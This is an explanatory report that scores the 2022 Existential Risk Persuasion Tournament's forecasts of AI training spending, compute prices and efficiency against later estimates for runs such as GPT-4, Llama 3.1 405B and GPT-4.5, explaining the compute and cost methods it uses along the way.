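# How the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's forecasts of AI training compute, training cost and investment compare with what happened

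## What the tournament asked and how forecasts were collected

The Forecasting Research Institute, led by the economist Ezra Karger, Josh Rosenberg and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The institute asked 169 participants for numerical forecasts about nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and artificial intelligence. The best-known results concern the probability that humanity dies out by 2100. Participants also forecast dozens of nearer-term, more measurable quantities, including how much developers would spend on computing for the largest AI system and how cheap that computing would become.

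Quantities like these are inputs to AI progress, meaning things that go into building a system, while a score on a mathematics test is an output. Many attempts to predict when very capable AI will arrive start from inputs, first estimating how much computing developers will be able to afford and then what AI systems built with it will be able to do. The earliest XPT deadlines fell at the end of 2024, so the input forecasts can now be compared with what happened, and their accuracy can be compared with that of the same people's forecasts of test results.

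*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argued a few months before the tournament that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit existential risk poorly, because feedback on accuracy arrives slowly and good proxies for distant outcomes are hard to find. The shorter-run questions, with deadlines in 2024, 2030 and 2050, partly addressed these problems. The organisers planned to measure how strongly accuracy at one date correlates with accuracy at the next, as the Forecasting Research Institute explained in July 2023 in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

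### Who took part

Participants were either superforecasters or experts. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions over a year or two, such as who would win a foreign election. The experts had studied one of the risks or worked on it in academic labs, think tanks or industry. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris 2024), Karger said that the organisers wrote to people in the relevant fields, asked their professional networks to share the invitation, and received about 500 applications. Two analysts then sorted applicants by publication record and work history, with a third to settle disagreements. The organisers took more experts on AI than on climate change because the tournament had more questions about AI.

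The Institute has published conflicting sizes for the two groups, though both versions total 169. Its series page, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, as does Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, a post written jointly with the Institute. When the organisers announced their first accuracy results in September 2025, they gave 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The later count is probably right, since it accompanied a new analysis of the individual forecasts.

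Karger called the experts a convenience sample, meaning people who were willing to spend four months on the project, and did not claim that they represent their fields. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which pays unusual attention to existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. According to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out.

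### Four stages, and what participants could earn

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams of either superforecasters or experts, with experts from all the fields mixed together, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged these teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could update again. Participants explained their forecasts in writing at every stage, producing more than five million words by Karger's estimate. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

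Every participant had to answer the questions about existential risk. For the 45 shorter-run questions, the organisers assigned each participant a random subset and let them answer more, so far fewer than 169 people answered any one AI question.

The recruitment notice, *Participate in the hybrid forecasting persuasion tournament*, asked for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks and offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. The minimum commitment was therefore 36 to 48 hours. A participant who worked only those hours and tried all 45 shorter-run questions would have had about an hour for each, with no time left for the risk questions or debate. One participant who commented on the announcement had recorded spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics. This schedule left little time for original research into topics such as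 the price history of computer chips.

The organisers held bonuses for accuracy in escrow to pay out in 2024 and 2030, so forecasts for those years could earn a bonus but forecasts for 2050 could not. They used a proper scoring rule, under which people expect to earn most by reporting what they really believe. For a 95th-percentile forecast, a standard rule of this type penalises each dollar by which the outcome exceeds the forecast 19 times as heavily as each dollar by which it falls short. Participants then minimise their expected penalty by naming the figure that they think the outcome has a 5% chance of exceeding.

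Because nobody could wait for the outcomes of the existential-risk questions, the organisers also asked participants to predict how superforecasters and experts would answer them, and rewarded those who came close. They paid separate cash prizes for persuasion to the participants whose comments and explanations their team members voted most useful.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the published account of the tournament, that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views on the risk questions. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that too few people gave both an early and a late forecast on the shorter-run questions for the organisers to measure convergence, so the Institute reported only final forecasts.

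### The input questions

Developers train a modern AI system by having a computer process a very large body of data and repeatedly adjust the system's internal numbers to improve its output. A training run is the computation that produces one trained model. Its training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, or FLOP, that it performs. FLOPS, with a capital S, is the number of these operations per second, and one GFLOPS is a billion operations per second. A petaFLOPS-day is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at a million billion operations per second, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

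Money and chip prices together determine how large a training run can be:

training compute (FLOP) = spending on the run (dollars) × FLOP per dollar

For example, a developer who spends $10 million at 10^18 FLOP per dollar gets a training run of 10^25 FLOP. Forecasting errors also multiply. If a group's forecasts are five times too low for spending and two times too low for FLOP per dollar, they imply a training run ten times too small. Efficiency is a separate factor because better training methods reach a given result with fewer operations, so a developer can benefit from them without buying more chips.

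Three XPT questions cover these quantities.

| Question | Wording | Forecast dates (end of year) |
|---|---|---|
| 46 | "How much will be spent on compute in the largest AI experiment" | 2024, 2030, 2050 |
| 47 | "the lowest price, in 2021 US dollars, of 1 GFLOPS", on a widely used processor | 2024, 2030, 2050 |
| 48 | "By what factor will training efficiency on ImageNet classification have improved over AlexNet" | 2024, 2030 |

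Question 46 is about the most expensive experiment, and its resolution criteria include unreleased models. This affects scoring because a company may keep its most expensive run private. Hadshar found no sign in the forecasters' written arguments that they had considered unreleased models, and could not tell whether they had overlooked the point or misread the criteria.

Question 47 uses a chip's initial retail price. Large AI companies buy or rent chips at a discount, so this overstates what they pay. The price is also for a rate of calculation, so converting it to FLOP per dollar requires assuming how long the chip will work. The result is proportional to that lifetime. One GFLOPS sustained for three years amounts to about 9.5 × 10^16 operations. If that capacity costs ten cents, a dollar buys about 9.5 × 10^17 FLOP, ignoring electricity costs and idle time.

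Question 48 concerns ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs on which researchers test image recognition. AlexNet is the neural network that won the associated competition in 2012. An efficiency factor of 100 would mean that a newer method matches AlexNet's accuracy with one hundredth of the training compute. The measure is precise, but it covers only image classification. By 2022 the most expensive training runs produced language models, for which efficiency may improve at a different rate.

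None of the three questions asked for the training compute of the largest run in FLOP, and the organisers did not use such a question when they later compared XPT forecasts with two outside models of AI progress, in Hadshar's post and in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. An XPT forecast of training compute therefore has to be derived by combining the answers on spending and price, which requires additional assumptions. There was a direct question on Metaculus, a website where members of the public make and update forecasts. *Maximum compute used in AI training* (2021) asked for the maximum compute ever used in training an AI experiment, in petaFLOPS-days.

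### From individual answers to a group forecast

For each of these questions, participants gave their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentile forecasts. The 5th percentile is the value a participant thought the outcome had a 5% chance of falling below, the 50th is the value they thought it was equally likely to land above or below, and the 95th is the value they thought it had a 5% chance of exceeding. Together, the percentiles show how confident a participant was, which a single best guess would not.

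The group's median forecast is the median of its members' 50th-percentile answers. The organisers combined the other percentiles in the same way, so the 90% interval runs from the median 5th-percentile answer to the median 95th-percentile answer. Fast progress corresponds to the top of the interval for spending and efficiency but to the bottom for price, because cheaper chips mean more computing.

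This interval describes the uncertainty of a typical member of the group, so it can leave out possibilities that a sizeable minority took seriously. Suppose that five people give 95th percentiles for spending of $60 million, $80 million, $100 million, $400 million and $2 billion. The group's upper bound is the median, $100 million, so an outcome of $300 million would count as a miss for the group even though it was within the range that two of the five had given. The interval also doesn't account for sampling error, which is how far the median might have moved if a different few dozen people had answered.

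There is still a good case for scoring medians. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which covers the 38 of 172 questions with known outcomes, taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual performance. Medians help when individual errors cancel out, so they don't correct an error that most of the group shares, such as reliance on the same outdated figure or mistaken trend.

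The samples behind the input medians are small. According to Hadshar, 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of the three questions, a little over a third of their group. Roughly 14 to 21 experts answered each one, of whom only about 5 to 7 were AI specialists. The organisers judged that too few for a separate analysis, so their expert figures on these questions pool AI researchers with specialists in biosecurity, nuclear weapons, climate change and general existential risk. With seven answers, the median is the fourth-highest, and one person changing their forecast can move it to the next answer. The superforecasters' medians are therefore a more reliable basis for comparison, and a gap between superforecasters and experts on any single input question deserves little weight.

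### Epoch AI and the second tournament

Scoring these forecasts requires measured outcomes, but companies rarely publish what a training run cost. Most of the figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Epoch AI's *Model counts* describes the group's dataset of publicly announced notable models for which it can estimate training compute. Its *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* estimates the cost of the computing for a system's final training run, excluding earlier experiments. These estimates can have wide margins of error for models whose developers disclose little.

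A second tournament, Metaculus' *Forecasting Our World in Data*, fills part of the gap that the XPT left, because it collected direct forecasts of training compute and investment in AI. It opened in October 2022, as XPT participants were entering their last forecasts, so participants in the two tournaments had nearly the same public information. It covered 30 measures of technology, development and social progress from Our World in Data, an online repository of statistics, and released ten questions on each of three dates, 12, 19 and 26 October.

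The Metaculus tournament was designed differently from the XPT. Its forecasters predicted each measure 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 years ahead, and a $20,000 prize pool rewarded accuracy at one and three years and well-argued comments on the longer horizons. Anyone could enter the public tournament, and a separate team of Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for their record, answered the same questions. In its launch post, Metaculus described weighting forecasters by their past performance, whereas the XPT's medians count every participant equally.

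Public participation was low. Metaculus asked forecasters how many people would predict on at least half the questions in its own tournament. The median forecast was about 31, and the actual number was 18.

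## Choosing the figures to score against

Scoring the XPT's input forecasts means relying on outsiders' estimates of compute and cost. Question 46, on spending, named no source for these estimates and left the outcome to a panel of experts if no authoritative source existed. The Forecasting Research Institute's account of the first resolved questions gives no outcome for training cost. Some later questions name their sources in advance. For example, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question on whether anyone will train a model with 10^27 FLOP before June 2027 relies on developers' own statements or Epoch AI's estimates.

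The choice of source matters because published figures for a model's "training cost" vary with what they include. For GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in March 2023, they range from $40 million to $800 million.

### Counting operations

A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train it on text divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. The total is therefore:

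training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, includes this arithmetic in an appendix. The calculation leaves out attention, the step that relates the tokens in a passage to one another, because it typically used less than 10% of the compute for the models in the paper.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a convenient test because Meta disclosed so much about it. Meta's Llama Team (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, reported 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens:

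6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The Llama Team published the same total. In the unit of the Metaculus question on maximum training compute, it is about 440,000 petaFLOPS-days.

NVIDIA has published a separate operation count for this model, which provides a check on the shortcut. It counts 2.17 × 10^16 operations for a passage of 8,192 tokens, or about 2.65 trillion per token, compared with 2.43 trillion under the rule of six. Attention would be expected to account for a difference of about this size, 9%. Over all 15.6 trillion tokens, NVIDIA's count would give 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP. An error of 9% is too small to matter when scoring a forecast that misses by a factor of two or more.

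In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so researchers count only those active parameters in the formula. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, does this when comparing its models' compute with that of others. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion for each token, someone who knew only the total would overestimate its training compute 20-fold.

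### Multiplying chips by time

Outsiders who don't know a model's size can start from the hardware:

training compute (FLOP) = chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical top speed that a training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which describes the methods behind the group's model database, gives 30–50% as typical for large runs.

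Meta's model card, the summary sheet that it publishes with a model, lists 30.84 million chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B on NVIDIA's H100 chip. The H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format for which Meta reported utilisation. The Llama Team reported 38–43% utilisation, depending on the configuration, with 41% for one that used 16,384 chips. At 41%, the calculation is:

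(3.084 × 10^7 hours) × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.41 ≈ 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 19% above the operation count. Attention could explain about half of the gap. Some of the rest may be time when chips were reserved but doing no useful work, since the Llama Team logged more than 400 interruptions from faulty chips, network problems and other causes. An outsider who knew the chip-hours but assumed 30–50% utilisation would have estimated 3.3–5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which includes the published total.

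Few developers disclose this much. In one analysis of growth in training compute, Epoch AI had utilisation estimates for only 22 models. A wrong guess about the number format can double the compute estimate, because the H100's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic is 1,979 trillion operations per second, about twice its peak in 16-bit arithmetic. For the most secretive developers, even the number of chips and the length of the run may come from press reports or leaks.

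Epoch AI's original guide, *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, covered only operation counting and chip-time. The group now prefers operation counting where the details are available, and has added a method for models about which almost nothing is public. For each of many tests, its researchers fit a curve relating compute to scores among models with known compute, then use the curves to estimate the compute that would produce the undisclosed model's scores. This is reasonable as a last resort, but because the estimates depend on test results, Epoch AI advises leaving them out of any analysis that relates compute to benchmark performance. A comparison of input forecasts with benchmark forecasts should also avoid relying on them.

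### Ways to price a run

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Epoch AI and Stanford University, is the most detailed public treatment of cost. Its three approaches estimate the amortised cost of the final training run, the cost of that run at cloud-rental prices, and the cost of developing the whole model. It also estimates what the hardware cost to buy.

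Amortised cost is the value that the hardware loses during the run, plus electricity. Cottier and colleagues assumed that chips lose value as better ones reach the market, falling to about 72% of their earlier value after a year. Over a run of a few months, the loss is close to:

hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

There are 8,760 hours in a year, and 0.32 is the yearly rate at which the hardware loses value in this approximation. The value per chip includes the chip's share of the server and of the network linking the servers. If each of Meta's H100s was worth $35,000 on this basis when training began (an illustrative figure), the hardware cost of 30.84 million chip-hours, or about 3,520 chip-years, would be about $40 million. Electricity would add a few million dollars.

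The depreciation rate doesn't affect the result much. When Cottier and colleagues varied it within its plausible range, their cost estimates fell by 15% or rose by 10% on average. Errors in the chip price and the number of chip-hours matter much more.

The cloud-rental method is simpler:

rental cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

The Llama run would have cost $62 million at $2 an hour and $93 million at $3, but it is difficult to choose the right price. Cottier and colleagues used the published rate for a three-year commitment by default, after asking cloud providers for quotes and learning that large customers can negotiate much lower prices than the advertised ones. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 put the cost of Llama 3.1 405B at about $170 million, or $5.50 for each chip-hour that Meta reported. Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 model of AI timelines Hadshar compared with the XPT forecasts,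 later wrote that big companies pay a third to a half of the rental price she had used. A discount of that size would reduce the AI Index figure to between $57 million and $85 million. However, Meta trained the model on its own clusters rather than renting them.

Total development cost covers the final run, the experiments, failed attempts and smaller models that precede it, and the pay of research staff. Cottier and colleagues estimated that development takes between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of the final run, with a median of 2.2. They based this on only a few cases. OpenAI used at least 14% of its GPT-3 compute outside the main run, counting only the smaller versions it published. Smaller versions took about 63% of the compute for BLOOM, an open model from the BigScience research collaboration. The developers of Meta's OPT-175B estimated their total cost at roughly twice that of the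 largest run.

Staff pay, including equity, made up 29–49% of development costs for the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined. They estimated that hardware for GPT-4 cost $90 million over the whole of development. Since hardware made up 47–64% of the total across the four models, the full cost was probably between $140 million and $190 million. For Google's Gemini Ultra, multiplying the $30 million cost of the final training run by 2.2 to cover other computing, then allowing for a 49% staff share, gives a total of about $130 million.

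Buying the hardware costs far more than using it for one training run. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the chips, servers and networking for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, 20 times the amortised cost of the run. The cloud-rental figures in the table come from the 2025 AI Index, and the whole-development figures are the rough calculations above.

| Measure | GPT-4 | Gemini Ultra |
|---|---|---|
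| Amortised hardware and energy, final run | $40 million | $30 million |
| Cloud rental, final run | $79 million | $192 million |
| Whole development, including staff | about $140–190 million | about $130 million |
| Purchase of the hardware | $800 million | – |

Whether GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra was more expensive to train depends on the measure. GPT-4 cost more by amortised cost, but less than half as much at rental prices. Across all the models in the study, rental estimates were about twice the amortised ones. The ratio was also two for GPT-4, but it was more than six for Gemini Ultra.

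Much of that difference comes from Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), AI chips it designs for itself and rents to others but has never sold. The chips have no sale price, so Cottier and colleagues estimated what they cost Google. For one recent version, they estimated about $2,200 per chip from manufacturing costs and about $12,100 by comparison with NVIDIA products of similar performance, then took the geometric mean, about $5,200. Using the higher figure would more than double the hardware part of Gemini Ultra's amortised cost. The rest of the difference presumably comes from Google's markup for outside customers.

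Cottier and colleagues could check their estimates against independently reported costs for only two models. From BLOOM's grant and energy records, they worked out that its final run cost about $1.2 million, which fell between their estimates of $0.8 million by amortised cost and $2 million by cloud rental. For OPT-175B, the cost calculated from Meta's training log was $1.98 million, higher than both the amortised estimate of $0.7 million and the cloud estimate of $1.5 million. Both runs were small by recent standards, and two cases can't establish much about runs 50 or 100 times as expensive. But they suggest that amortised cost belongs at the low end of a plausible range.

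Epoch AI's more recent work on cost includes the accounts of whole companies. According to *The finances of AI*, updated in November 2026, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of that year. A company's total spending also covers experiments and the computing that serves its customers, so it isn't comparable with a forecast for a single training run. Capital spending on data centres is an even broader measure.

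### Which measure fits question 46

Money "spent on compute in the largest AI experiment" excludes salaries. The hardware's purchase price is also a poor fit, because the owner keeps the chips after the run and can reuse them. If OpenAI had used the same $800 million cluster for ten runs, counting the full price each time would give $8 billion of spending on $800 million of equipment.

"Experiment" is harder to interpret. It could mean a single training run, or it could also include the trial runs that led up to it, which would raise the cost by a factor of 1.2 to 4. The narrower reading is more natural and matches how forecasters approached the question, since the past costs they cited in their written arguments, such as $4.6 million for GPT-3, were for training a single model.

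This leaves amortised cost and cloud rental. Cottier and colleagues recommend amortised cost for the largest models where the data allow it, because developers usually own their hardware or rent it on private terms. Rental price is closer to what most people would understand by money "spent", and it includes buildings and maintenance, which the amortised figures leave out. Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be*, a separate question covering several years, has resolved at $178 million for one of them, far closer to the rental estimates than to the amortised ones. Both measures are defensible for question 46, and a forecast's score shouldn't depend on picking the more convenient one.

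### Runs that outsiders learn about late or never

Question 46 covers unreleased models, but Epoch AI counts only announced ones, so the public record may omit the most expensive run, though it can't overstate the number of large runs. If an undisclosed run cost more than any on record, forecasts that look too low were even further off, and a forecast that looks too high might turn out to be right.

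Training runs can also finish months before they are announced. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, while the XPT was under way, and announced it seven months later. The largest run in the world may therefore have been complete when participants entered their final forecasts, though they had no public information about it. Cotra had allowed for this delay in her own work. She specified that she was forecasting when developers would complete runs of a given size, and that publication would come noticeably later.

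Grok-3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, is the important case at the first XPT deadline, the end of 2024. It was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and xAI released it in February 2025. When Cottier and colleagues didn't know when a run had ended, they assumed that it was 60 days before publication, which would mean that xAI finished training Grok-3 in December 2024. If the gap was somewhat shorter, the run ended in January, but xAI would still have spent most of the computing money by the end of December. That is a good argument for counting Grok-3, since the question asks about spending by the end of 2024. One argument for leaving it out is that nobody outside xAI could have confirmed the run at the deadline.

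### Later stages of training, and inflation

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. They then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems, sometimes with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. The Llama Team avoided complex reinforcement learning for Llama 3.1, so that model's pretraining figure is probably close to the total for all its training.

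Other developers have put much more compute into reinforcement learning, which makes it less clear what counts as part of a training run. Epoch AI records fine-tuning, meaning further training of an already trained model, separately from its main figure for training compute, and it classifies the work partly by how the developers describe it. If a company used 10^26 FLOP for pretraining and another 5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the database could list the run at either 1.0 or 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, depending on how Epoch AI classified the later stage. Question 46 doesn't specify how to treat this case, but spending on reinforcement learning is clearly spending on compute, so a high estimate should include it. This will probably matter more for the 2030 deadline than for 2024.

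Inflation matters much less here than the choice between amortised cost and cloud rental. Question 46 doesn't specify which year's dollars to use, unlike question 47, and Cottier and colleagues give their costs in 2023 dollars. US consumer prices rose by about 12% between 2021 and 2023, so GPT-4's $40 million would be about $36 million in 2021 dollars. Inflation would make a substantial difference to the 2050 forecasts, since at 2.5% a year prices would roughly double between 2022 and 2050.

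### How wrong the estimates could be

Cottier and colleagues estimated 90% ranges for their cost estimates by simulating the errors in each input. For a model trained on purchased graphics chips, such as GPT-4, the true amortised cost should lie between 0.3 and 4 times the estimate, so GPT-4's $40 million could be anywhere from $12 million to $160 million. For models trained on TPUs, the range is 0.2 to 5 times the estimate, or $6 million to $150 million for Gemini Ultra. Each range covers most of the disagreement between measures.

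Epoch AI grades its compute estimates by confidence. The true value should be within a factor of 3 of the estimate for those rated "confident", 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative", the last a range of almost three orders of magnitude. By these criteria, Llama 3.1 405B belongs in the "confident" grade because Meta reported its size, data and compute directly. Epoch AI's example of a speculative estimate is GPT-4, which relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time.

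This makes the cost range for GPT-4 look too narrow. Cost is proportional to chip-hours, so if GPT-4's compute is uncertain by a factor of 31, a cost derived from the same reports can hardly be accurate to within a factor of four. Cottier and colleagues calculated their ranges for the method in general, not for GPT-4, its least documented case. When a score would depend on GPT-4 alone, it is safer to use a better-documented run that leads to the same verdict. Llama 3.1 405B is such a run for the end of 2024. It may not have been the most expensive run by then, but Meta's disclosures make its chip-hours much more certain than any figure for GPT-4.

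### A rule for scoring

Given these uncertainties, a fair score compares forecasts with both a low and a high actual value. For question 46, both values measure the cost of the computing used in one training run, excluding staff and earlier experiments. The low value is the amortised cost of the most expensive run announced by the deadline. The high value is the cloud-rental cost, including reinforcement learning, of the most expensive run that a developer had probably paid for by the deadline, even if it was announced soon afterwards. For forecasts of compute, the low and high values differ only in which runs and training stages they include.

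Where a figure has a low and a high value, a 90% interval is wrong only if both values are above it or both are below it. For GPT-4's cost, the values are $40 million and $79 million. An interval with a top of $30 million would be too low under either measure. An interval from $20 million to $60 million would contain only one of the values, so its score should remain open. An interval from $50 million to $70 million would contain neither, but its score should also remain open because the true cost could easily lie between the two values.

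Medians should be scored differently, by the size of the error, because a single number will almost never match the outcome exactly. A median forecast of $20 million would be too low by a factor of two against the low value and about four against the high one, and a scorer should report both factors.

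## Scoring the forecast of training cost

The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was $60 million. By outside estimates, the true cost was probably between $190 million and $390 million, so the superforecasters' figure was too low by a factor of 5 to 11. By July 2025, at least one developer had spent more on a single run than the superforecasters' median forecast for 2050.

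### What the participants forecast

The superforecasters' 90% interval for the end of 2024 ran from $10 million to $70 million. A typical superforecaster therefore saw a 5% chance that any run would cost more than $70 million. Some teams expected lower costs than the group as a whole, and Hadshar mentions one with a median of $25 million.

According to Ajeya Cotra's *Language models surprised us* (2023), both groups' median forecasts for 2030 were between about $100 million and $180 million. Cotra doesn't say which group gave which figure, but the superforecasters' median was probably lower, since their forecast for 2024 was.

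The 2050 median follows from the doubling time that Hadshar published. Between the superforecasters' medians for 2024 and 2050, spending doubles every 8.4 years. The 26 years between those dates contain 3.1 doublings, which multiply spending by about 8.6:

$35 million × 2^(26 ÷ 8.4) ≈ $300 million

The same method works for the ends of the interval. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives yearly growth of 6.4% at the low end and 11% at the high end. Over 26 years, $10 million grows to about $50 million at the low rate, and $70 million grows to about $1 billion at the high rate.

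| | End of 2024 | End of 2030 | End of 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median | $35 million | probably about $100 million | about $300 million |
| Superforecasters, 90% interval | $10–70 million | – | about $50 million to $1 billion |
| Experts, median | $60 million | probably about $180 million | – |

In a comment under Cotra's post, Lukas Finnveden pointed to charts in the tournament's report in which the experts' forecasts start far above the superforecasters' and fall after discussion, while the superforecasters' rise a little. If so, the discussion moved the experts away from the right answer.

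### The most expensive run by the end of 2024

Three of the runs that developers had announced by the deadline are candidates for the most expensive. Cottier and colleagues put the amortised cost of GPT-4 at $40 million and of Gemini Ultra at $30 million. Llama 3.1 405B probably cost slightly more than either. Its total, including electricity, was around $45 million at an illustrative $35,000 per chip. Ukrainska Pravda's *Training the Grok 4 AI cost $490 million* credits Epoch AI with the finding that xAI's Grok 4 cost nine times as much as Llama 3, which would put Llama's cost at about $54 million. A round $50 million is a fair low value for scoring.

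Gemini Ultra cost the most of the three at rental prices ($192 million in the AI Index), followed by Llama 3.1 405B (about $170 million) and GPT-4 ($79 million).

The high value should come from a run that a developer had paid for by the end of 2024, even if the announcement came later. The best candidate is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI thinks that training probably began in May 2024 and ended in September. From satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona and other evidence, its researchers estimated that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 for each chip-hour. Each range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Taking the geometric mean of each gives:

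63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

If the errors in the three inputs are independent, there is about an 80% chance that the cost was between $205 million and $750 million. If all three inputs were at the bottom of their ranges, the cost would be $130 million.

Rental price suits this run better than most, because OpenAI rented nearly all of its computing from cloud companies in 2024. The amortised cost of the same chips would be about $265 million, again at $35,000 per chip and including roughly $30 million for electricity. Neither figure covers the trial runs that OpenAI used to prepare for the final one. If "experiment" in question 46 included all the computing behind a model, the multiplier of 1.2 to 4 that Cottier and colleagues estimated would raise the rental cost to between $470 million and $1.6 billion. OpenAI could have afforded this, since Epoch AI estimates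 that it spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. The rental cost of $390 million is 8% of that total.

Grok-3 also supports a figure well above $100 million. xAI used more than 10^26 FLOP to train it, and had probably spent most of the money by the deadline. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, which would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. The run used more compute than that, so $140 million is closer to a minimum than a best estimate.

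Cottier and colleagues cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that developers would probably spend even more, close to a billion dollars, on a single run in 2024. They read this as an amortised cost. No central estimate for a known 2024 run comes near that level, so the statement is too weak as evidence to set the high value, but it is a reason to doubt that $390 million is an exaggeration.

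Cheap training runs don't affect the score because question 46 concerns only the largest experiment. This applies to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, even if its reported cost of $6 million is correct. Visual Capitalist's *Charted* describes that figure as disputed.

### The size of the error

An error in orders of magnitude is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the actual value and the forecast:

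error = log10(actual ÷ forecast)

For example, Metaculus resolved one year of its question on the most expensive training run at $178 million. That is 5.1 times the superforecasters' forecast of $35 million (0.71 orders of magnitude higher) and 3.0 times the experts' forecast of $60 million (0.47 orders of magnitude higher).

That resolution is too low to be for 2025, when Grok 4 cost far more. The superforecasters were low by a factor of 5.1 if it is for 2024, and by at least that much if it is for 2023, because the most expensive run by the end of 2024 can't have cost less than one from the year before.

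The next table applies the same calculation to the estimates for individual runs. The errors in brackets are in orders of magnitude.

| Measure and run | Actual cost | Superforecasters ($35 million) | Experts ($60 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortised, announced by the deadline: Llama 3.1 405B | about $50 million | too low by 1.4 times (0.15) | too high by 1.2 times (0.08) |
| Rental, announced by the deadline: Gemini Ultra | $192 million | too low by 5.5 times (0.74) | too low by 3.2 times (0.51) |
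| Amortised, paid for by the deadline: GPT-4.5 | about $265 million | too low by 7.6 times (0.88) | too low by 4.4 times (0.65) |
| Rental, paid for by the deadline: GPT-4.5 | about $390 million | too low by 11 times (1.05) | too low by 6.5 times (0.81) |

The score depends heavily on the choice of measure. Both medians look good if cost is amortised and only models announced by 31 December 2024 are counted, but that combination is hard to defend because question 46 explicitly counts unreleased models.

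The superforecasters' 90% interval, which had an upper limit of $70 million, is a more demanding test than their median. Under a strict reading of the scoring rule, it is unclear whether the interval contained the actual cost, since $50 million is inside it and $390 million is outside. If GPT-4.5 counts, the cost was almost certainly above the interval. The lowest cost that Epoch AI's inputs allow is $130 million, nearly twice the upper limit, and the equivalent amortised cost is about $125 million.

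The interval was also narrow for such an uncertain quantity. The superforecasters' median was $35 million, and their percentiles left only a 5% chance of a cost above $70 million, which is one doubling higher. The Metaculus figure of $178 million is 2.3 doublings above the median. If a forecaster's uncertainty followed a lognormal curve (a bell curve on a scale where every doubling is the same distance), the chance of a result that high would be less than one in ten thousand. Few people's real beliefs follow such a curve in the tails, so the exact odds mean little, but a typical participant who gave these percentiles still put little probability on a cost far above the median.

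In July 2023, nine months after forecasting closed, Hadshar called the 2024 forecast inaccurate, based on Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training cost. This proved correct, but the evidence for it was thin. The estimate was then about $50 million, and Cottier and colleagues later reduced it to $40 million, only 14% above the median forecast and well inside the interval. An outcome slightly above the median doesn't indicate poor forecasting, since half of all outcomes should be above it. The training runs of late 2023 and 2024 exceeded the median by much more.

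The experts did better than the superforecasters on three of the four measures in the table, and both groups were close on the first. But so few experts answered that the difference is weak evidence of which group forecasts spending better in general.

### When spending passed the medians for 2030 and 2050

Question 46 is about the largest experiment by each date, so the answer can't fall over time. Once a developer has spent more than the 2030 median on one experiment, that median is certain to be too low, even before 2030.

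Gemini Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023, cost an estimated $192 million to train at rental prices, above the whole $100 million to $180 million range of 2030 medians. The announcement came 13 months after forecasting closed and seven years before the deadline. However, the amortised estimate for the same run is only $30 million, which makes the date of passing the medians less certain. The evidence from GPT-4.5 is stronger, because OpenAI had probably passed both ends of the range on either measure by September 2024.

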